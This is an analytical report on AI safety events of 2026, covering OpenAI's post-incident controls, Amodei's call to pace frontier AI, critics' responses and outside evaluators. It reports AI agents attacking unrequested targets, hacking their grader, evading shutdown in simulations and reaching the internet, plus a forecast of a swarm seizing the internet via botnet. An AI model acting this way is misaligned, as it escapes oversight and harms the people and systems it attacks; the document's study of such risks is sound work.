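- On 18 November it said that it could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Detected internet access now stops a job automatically.

These measures directly address the September failure. Cutting the connection altogether is the more convincing fix because it depends less on anyone reacting in time. A fast switch still needs a person or program to decide to use it, and OpenAI's automatic stop had already failed once.

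### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI searched billions of old runs for misconduct that might never have come to light, and it notified dozens of organisations. No law required it to do either. At the time, Alabama's attorney general was demanding documents by subpoena and the Senate was investigating, and each disclosure could help someone sue the company. Marcus, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), predicted that the New York Times headline would be "Exhibit One" in any such lawsuit and called for the management's removal.

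The pauses also cost money. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. One person told Reuters that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August. Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes, however, that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that it launched a range of more autonomous products the same day.

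Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, blamed much of the trouble on OpenAI's poor security and careless training, but said its competitors were not much better. In September, OpenAI said it wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. It deserves credit for that, because its own framework still lets it decide what counts as an incident and when to publish it.

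Such a system needs employees who will speak up. OpenAI raised doubts about whether they would when, soon after the accord, it dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This supports Pusateri's claim that employees had ways to object. The two who emailed the executives had used one of these, but the tests went ahead on schedule.

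## What did Dario Amodei ask for, and why?

The OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring were overruled because of a release schedule. On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that the whole industry, including his own company, was moving too fast. He wrote that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up.

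Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned with a public post accusing the two companies of gambling with everyone's lives. The post had more than 160 million views by the weekend, according to *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that Amodei was not necessarily replying to Coxon. Amodei gave the events of the summer as his reasons.

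### Slower, but not stopped

Amodei distinguished pacing from a pause. Companies would keep training models, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". But each company would have to take enough time to align its models and put safeguards around them, and outside evaluators would have to confirm that it had.

A pause stops work for a period, regardless of how the safety work is going. Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, is closer to a condition for continuing. It might delay a laboratory whose safety work is in good order by a few weeks. A laboratory with a model it does not understand might have to wait most of a year, and an outsider would struggle to tell that from a pause. The two ideas differ, but how much depends on how strictly the condition is applied.

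He does not want to stop AI development altogether, because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also has personal reasons to care. In a CBS interview on 13 September, reported in 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he said his father had died of hepatitis C, which became curable a few years later. Treatment cured about 40 per cent of patients when his father died, and a later drug raised that to 95 per cent. On this view, delay would also lead to deaths. He told CBS that he opposed an outright ban of the kind proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose bill against artificial superintelligence carried prison terms of up to 20 years.

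Amodei also did not want to rely on an off switch. He said that a powerful enough model could evade attempts to shut it down, and that Anthropic had seen models do so in simulations. If he is right, developers have to be careful before a model reaches that level, because they may not be able to correct mistakes afterwards.

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether Anthropic's chief was changing his doctrine, and in part he was. Anthropic's founders had bet that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In September he still believed in that race, but he no longer thought that spending more on safety was enough if capabilities kept growing at the same speed.

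Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or of cyberattacks. In his view, slowing down to study those dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

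The summer's incidents partly support him. By re-running its models' break-ins, Anthropic learned things that nobody could have learned from a 2023 chatbot. But a sceptic can use the comparison with bacteria against him. If models at critical levels differ from today's as much as today's differ from 2023's, a year or two of studying current models may teach developers less than Amodei hopes.

### AI that builds AI

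Two developments changed his mind. One is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems have become better at building the next generation of AI.

In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI models help build their successors. Engineers use the current model to write code, run experiments and pick out promising results, so the next model arrives sooner or turns out better. That model is then better at the same research, which helps with the one after it. People limit the speed of this loop as long as they do the slow parts of the work, but it can speed up as models take over more of those parts. Amodei says the process is starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that, if left alone, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems, and he writes that developers should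 pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

In June, Amodei had wanted a regulator to have the power to block releases. That power no longer seemed sufficient to him, because a model that its developer never releases can still help build its successor.

Amodei gives limited evidence for the acceleration he describes. Where he introduces the claim, he cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of AI speeding up their research, but gives no measurement of how much faster progress has become. The companies are in the best position to know, but they also benefit when investors think their models are powerful, and outsiders cannot easily check what happens inside their research departments. Still, saying that its products are getting ahead of its ability to control them would be an odd way for a company to promote itself.

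In the CBS interview, Amodei explained the speed of AI progress with a series of doublings (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32) and placed the present at the bend where the curve steepens. This is slightly misleading, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals has no bend, and the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on how one draws the graph. In the essay he makes the stronger claim that the growth itself has sped up. He admitted to CBS that he had been predicting fast progress for years but had not appreciated what it would feel like.

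### The forecast about swarms

The other development was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the grader that scored them. He relies on the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues, whose findings support most of this description. "Fanatically" goes further than the evidence, since a few agents refused and the investigators could not be sure why the rest acted as they did.

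The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and Amodei expected readers to dismiss it for that reason. He thought a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He also expected people to blame one careless company. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

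In the forecast that made the headlines, Amodei wrote that, given the speed of progress, he worried a more capable swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months of the essay's publication, or between March and September 2027. It would do this with a persistent botnet, a large group of hijacked computers under common control that is hard to remove. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the possible scale to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

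Amodei attached no probability to the forecast, and he hedged it with "worry" and "could be capable." It applies only to a swarm that is much more capable than OpenAI's and no better aligned. He was claiming that such a swarm would be able to do this, which is weaker than claiming that one will. Berkowitz's opening summary, that rogue swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months, omits those conditions, although the article later quotes the full sentence. When CBS asked whether this was a five-alarm fire, Amodei called it a warning sign and said there was no need to panic that day.

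The Hugging Face attack fell far short of what Amodei describes. OpenAI's agents broke into one company with credentials that users had left exposed, and the attack faded when many of the agents, all running on OpenAI's own computers, stopped at once. A botnet that survives its makers' attempts to stop it is harder to build. But it would not need a frontier model on every hijacked machine, because ordinary malicious code would be enough, such as the booby-trapped package that Mythos 5 published.

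The forecast is therefore a serious possibility, but it is hard to treat as an estimate. Amodei does not define "the entire internet", and a year without such a takeover in 2027 would not refute him, since better alignment or better defences could also explain it. A weaker forecast would also support slowing down, because a swarm able to seize even a small part of the world's servers would be reason enough to want better safeguards first.

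### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. He could take one himself, which was to let in embedded evaluators, outside safety testers who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. He named METR as an example. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training processes that produce them. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. 瓦砾村夫 reports that Amodei described the access as permanent in the post announcing the essay.

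Amodei had a good reason for wanting embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Even long reports can therefore leave out what matters. An embedded evaluator would also be there before anyone knew there was something to investigate, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack came in afterwards.

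When an alarm went off at OpenAI on 27 June, the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. An outsider with an employee's access could have seen the alarm and the agents' message board, and might have judged the danger better because they had no product schedule to protect. They might also have missed the danger, because a small team monitoring billions of test and training runs would have to rely heavily on the company's own tools to decide what to read.

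Amodei's list of duties for the evaluators does not include stopping a training run. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, which is the weakest part of his plan. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from a nonprofit can report that a company has broken its promise but cannot fine the company.

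The objection is sound against Anthropic's promise as it stood in September, but weaker against the whole plan, because Amodei wanted governments to make the arrangement compulsory. He told CBS that the evaluators might one day come from a government body. On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, also called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Until such a law exists, the main penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment, which Anthropic has some reason to fear because it is about to sell shares to the public.

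Anthropic gave up fairly little by going first, though it accepted the risk that outsiders would leak its research or expose its failures while its rivals' failures stayed hidden. Letting an outside evaluator watch a training run does not slow the run down, but it makes a later slowdown easier to agree on, because no laboratory is likely to trust a competitor's promise to slow down unless somebody independent can check that the competitor is keeping it. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too.

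### Limits shared by the laboratories

Amodei's plan would slow AI down through what he calls democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. The obvious obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. He told CBS that the government had to be present when companies discussed how fast they could safely release products.

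The word "unchecked" in his phrase suggests that a company could go faster if evaluators had checked its work, which fits his idea of pacing as a condition. Such a limit adapts to circumstances, but evaluators would have to make hard judgements about whether a model is safe, under pressure from a company waiting to proceed. A fixed limit, such as a minimum interval between generations of models, would be much easier to enforce, but it would delay careful developers as long as careless ones.

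Whoever writes the limit also has to choose what to measure. Computing power is relatively easy to count, but if AI systems are discovering better ways to train AI, a laboratory can make rapid progress without adding chips. That is the acceleration that worries Amodei. Evaluators could instead measure how much of a laboratory's research its models do, but they would need deep access, and the company could easily dispute the result.

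In the CBS interview, Amodei spoke mostly about standards for releasing models, and perhaps for the pace of releases. Those standards would protect customers but do little about either concern in his essay, because the self-improvement loop runs inside the laboratory and most of the Hugging Face attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To address these concerns, the shared limits have to cover training and internal use.

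Slowing down is also the step where going first would hurt, because a laboratory that does it alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. Amodei's company, Anthropic, had said that a pause by one laboratory would change "who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing alone.

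Anthropic had more to lose from a slowdown than most developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that it was winning the race, had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to list its shares while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Because it was ahead, a limit that bound everyone would also suit it better than it would suit a company trying to catch up. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is probably true of the leader, but a firm in fourth place might see a shared limit as a way of keeping it there, and coordinated pacing would need that firm's agreement too.

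### Coordination with China

In the last step, the United States and other democracies would seek whatever agreements they can reach with authoritarian governments, which in practice means China above all. They would not assume that compliance would be easy to verify.

It is hard to see how the checks would work in China. Embedded evaluators could enter a Chinese laboratory only if Beijing let them in and allowed them to report freely. Without them, foreign governments could try to count chips and watch data centres from outside, but they would have trouble telling what the machines were being used for. A government would also risk more than a company by slowing down first, because it would be risking what it sees as national security rather than a place in the market.

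Amodei's toughest dilemma is what to do if China does not slow down. He shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's fear that China could take the lead in AI, and considers that prospect a "grave danger" to America and everyone else. He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

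According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could overtake them. To extend that lead, he urged the American government to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted it to act against chip smugglers and keep Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely.

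The two halves of the answer fit together in a simple sum:

longest slowdown without falling behind = present lead + delay that the controls cause in China

Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and the controls delay China by another four. The Americans could then take an extra year to reach a given level of capability, but they would get there at the same time as their Chinese rivals. If the lead is only a few months and the controls achieve little, the Americans could not take the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants without falling behind. He writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, but this can be true only of a slowdown well short of the maximum, because using all the available time would eliminate the lead.

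The calculation may be too pessimistic. If Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from American models, they will slow down somewhat when the Americans do, and the lead will last longer. The calculation also depends on somebody knowing how long the lead is. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what a country would have to lead in, since one country might have the best model for mathematics and the other more robots in its factories. An American company that dislikes waiting would also have an incentive to report that Chinese developers were close behind.

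Bauschard also doubts the premise that a Chinese lead in AI models would bring military domination, because drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well as software. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He argues that an overwhelming American lead would be dangerous too, because Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before it was too late.

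A deeper difficulty is that, by Amodei's own account of the risk, a misaligned swarm could take over the internet wherever its developers were. If Chinese projects are as careless about alignment as he expects, American caution removes only the American share of the danger. Slowing down until China catches up does nothing about the rest, which only an agreement that binds China would address. His remark that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks also reads oddly in an essay prompted by an American company's failure to prevent one.

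The controls make that agreement harder to get. The commerce ministry in Beijing took the essay as more evidence that America seeks "technological hegemony", Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet advocates measures to slow China down and widen the American lead. That description is fair. Amodei told CBS with some amusement that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. His position may still be coherent, since a country may be more willing to bargain when it is behind and knows that it will stay behind. But it may also decide that the other side wants to keep it weak, which is how Beijing first responded.

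The AI Futures Project would reverse the order. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate very hard (Lifland, 2026). If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland's response to Amodei's November sequel, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary.

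That fallback is close to what Amodei proposed to do from the start. The dispute between them is largely about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, the American lead, with some help from export controls, might just provide enough time, and Amodei's answer works. If it takes a decade, his answer only postpones the danger, and the effort he would put into widening the lead might be better directed at a treaty. Pausing during negotiations is also a serious risk, because it uses up the lead and the talks could still fail. Amodei's answer is a good argument for beginning a modest slowdown without waiting for Beijing, but a much weaker argument that a modest slowdown will be enough.

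### How slow, and who decides

In September, Amodei asked companies to take "adequate time" and wanted the extra year or two to come before "critical levels of capability", but a regulator could not enforce either phrase as it stands. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls the comparison he made at the time, to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop the car. The comparison assumes that the edge is close and that driving more slowly doesn't help the driver find it, whereas Amodei thinks developers can learn where the dangers are as they go. In November, Amodei (2026) gave his first concrete figure for the slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offering a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

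Amodei gave several partial answers about who should set the speed. When the CBS interviewer doubted that inspectors could keep up with the technology, Amodei replied that they could say what speed they could keep up with, and that this might help set the upper limit. The idea is attractive because it ties the pace of development to the pace of checking. It would also give whoever pays for the evaluators a great deal of influence, since a larger team could approve faster progress. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot currently keep up. A limit set at the speed of the slowest institution would be close to the pause that Amodei rejects.

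He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. He did not explain how a public decision would bind a laboratory. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. The assembly might decide more fairly than executives who have a financial stake in the result, but it would still need a government to enforce its decisions. In September 2026 no American law limited how fast a company could train its next model, and each laboratory's executives still decided the speed.

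## Who joined the call to slow down, and what did critics say?

Others in the industry had asked for a slower pace before Amodei did. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to prepare for a slowdown, and six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for voluntary slowdowns. By the evening of 12 September, the heads of three rival laboratories had publicly agreed with Amodei, though only one of them, Altman, promised that day to take action at his own company.

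### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies that build frontier models. The total passed 1,200 a day later.

Mowshowitz reprints the short letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American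 government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signatories wanted a way to slow down but were not asking anyone to use it yet, The Decoder noted. This allowed people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. A third OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

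Support was strongest at Anthropic. By one count on the first evening, 546 of its employees had signed, about 10 per cent of its staff, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The seniority of some signatories mattered more than how many people signed. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of safety. Musk's company was notably absent.

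Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future", but Altman already treated it as more urgent. In a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against each new level of capability.

In early September the calls became more urgent, and people began addressing them to the companies themselves. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the laboratories in a letter to work together on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two days later Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind", in which he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling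 at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman reposted the essay and called it important.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously. On 8 September, after four months there, he resigned and left the industry.

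"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the post that CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, and said people in the industry expressed more fear in private than in public.

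Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, so this was less of an exposé than the reaction to it suggests. He was worried about what the company would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also stresses that he did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under. Stronger evidence that schedules were already taking priority over safety came three weeks later from OpenAI, when the two employees' emails about monitoring became public.

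In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, Coxon said the industry was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He offered no evidence for the date that outsiders could check. Evan Hubinger, a serving Anthropic executive who leads alignment science there, backed him on the underlying fear. Hubinger posted that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His percentage is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and other researchers give far lower figures. His remark about the missing plan is more informative because describing the state of that work is his job.

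An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". But Coxon had made some brief suggestions. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American laboratories more achievable. He wrote that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it would happen anyway.

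### 12 September, hour by hour

Altman had already told employees that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work. On Friday 11 September, he recorded an interview with Fortune in which he ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026. The remaining events took place within nine hours on Saturday. The times below are Eastern and come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

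Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. About an hour later Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right." Musk had warned about AI for years but had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. He then repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater risk to mankind than nuclear weapons, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

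Altman replied at 12.30 p.m. in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would "do the same."

Hassabis waited until 7 p.m. to respond and was the most guarded. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

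Berkowitz counts this as the four biggest laboratories endorsing slower development, but the strength of their endorsements varied widely. Musk's three words could apply to the whole essay or only to its warning. Hassabis endorsed the general direction but left every detail open, including how much Google would slow down. Neither man made a promise about his own company in his post. Altman did promise to admit evaluators, but that alone would not slow development.

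He went further in the Fortune interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), saying that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it and that it is aligned with what they intend. He said business demands would not override this. Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that the company had also discussed pausing whenever its models reached a new level of capability, which would be a change of plan. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models eight days after Altman's post, but only because an agent had got onto the live internet.

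Altman attached fewer conditions than Amodei. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He was right about steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or holding back a model, but an agreement with competitors to develop more slowly could need an exemption. Altman seemed to want such an agreement too, as he had suggested to Fortune that the leading companies might be close to announcing a pact. Even an American exemption might not be enough, because the companies would have nobody to ask for the equivalent in Europe, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

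Altman also wanted governments outside the United States to be involved. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, he had told officials that some things would "go very wrong with cybersecurity" unless people acted urgently. He told Fortune that America and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete for the lead. On 23 September, the day Albanese announced the Medicare break-in, he briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI.

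The pact did not appear in the form Altman had hinted at. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that at the end of November Altman and Brockman wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. A limit on capability is stricter in principle than a limit on the pace of development, but the companies would first have to agree on how to measure capability. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman described to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, but getting every frontier developer to agree would be difficult.

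### Should the companies set their own limits?

Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, believes Amodei is sincere. But he objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He argues that Amodei has only ever sought rules that would favour Anthropic, such as requiring everyone to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already runs.

Part of this criticism is unfair. Amodei had asked in June for a regulator that could block his own releases, and Anthropic called for a national testing law on the day the essay came out. Honest evaluators might also judge Anthropic unfavorably, since one of its models committed 17 of the 19 violations in the British government's hacking exercise.

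Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators' independence. He asks who would pay them, and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, he expects them to apply for those jobs eventually. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while Enron was paying it. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority there that the company could withdraw.

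A government could collect a levy from every laboratory and choose the evaluators itself, so that no laboratory pays its own evaluators. The shortage of qualified people would be harder to solve, because almost everyone who can judge a frontier training run has worked at one of these companies or could earn far more by joining one.

OpenAI's use of evaluators has since provided a test. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the company chose well but judges that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Each group gets the material that OpenAI considers necessary for a particular investigation:

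- Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run.
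- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.
- Transluce, which had found the agents' attempt to hack the Education Department, is the fourth.

These are serious investigations, and no law required OpenAI to allow them. Goodfire's refusal also shows that an evaluator can turn down the kind of money Karpf worries about. But an employee may come across something nobody had thought to investigate, as OpenAI's staff did in May when they noticed agents on the message board. Assessors who see records selected for a particular purpose are less likely to make such discoveries. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The voluntary promise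 had narrowed within about nine weeks, as Karpf would have predicted.

He would instead use existing law. He cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, could be far more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. This would avoid waiting for Congress, and penalties might make companies more careful. But it works poorly for the danger that worries Amodei. An agency usually can't act until harm has been done, and the summer's attacks did little. If a swarm did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a fine would come too late.

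### Does slowing down save them money?

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, offered a less flattering explanation in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026). He suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

The argument behind this suspicion is economic. If two laboratories each planned to spend $40 billion on their next models and only one cut its budget by half, it would save $20 billion but might lose its customers to the other. If both cut by half, each would save $20 billion and neither would fall behind. Executives would therefore have a financial reason to want shared limits even if they thought AI was perfectly safe. This is also why such agreements raise concerns under competition law.

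Anthropic's finances only partly fit the theory. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, so it does not need a truce to survive. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times the cash it held. If its models improve more slowly, it would still have to pay for that computing power but may find it harder to earn the revenue to do so. It could partly offset this by using the computers to serve existing customers instead of training new models.

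OpenAI had a better reason to want relief, because it was seeking tens of billions of dollars from private investors. Yet in August it had already accepted delays and extra monitoring costs without any agreement that its competitors would too. A firm mainly trying to save money would have waited for them.

Money helps explain why all the executives preferred a shared slowdown to slowing down alone. That does not make the danger any smaller, and someone who sincerely feared the race would also choose a shared slowdown. What the companies do with the money and time could help separate the motives. If they spend the savings on alignment, the suspicion that they acted for money becomes much weaker.

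Berkowitz also suggests a political motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and legislators had begun to think that restraining AI would win votes. By publicly putting safety first, the companies might avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This motive may well have affected the timing, but Amodei and Pachocki had signed the employees' letter in July, before Coxon's post caused alarm in Washington in September.

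### The share sales

Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share offerings in history, at a valuation the Wall Street Journal put at $2 trillion, so a warning that its technology might soon be too powerful to control could work as an advertisement. Sacks and Trump had similar suspicions. Karpf's version was that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Altman, by contrast, did delay taking OpenAI public. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public," he told Fortune, given everything happening with safety. He wanted OpenAI to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Ma also recalls a more ordinary reason for waiting. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards listing in 2027, after shares in Musk's SpaceX jumped on their debut and then fell quickly. Markets were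 still unsettled in September because of the war with Iran. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but he gave up less by delaying than it seemed.

A private company still answers to investors who want growth as much as public shareholders do, though a listing adds quarterly results and the risk of shareholder lawsuits when the stock price falls.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages, or 28 per cent, cover risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. The risk section runs to almost 70,000 words. Meta's risk section had about 15,600, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

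Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. In September Amodei had presented that second possibility as a danger to the public. The prospectus lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, and damage to the company's reputation and business.

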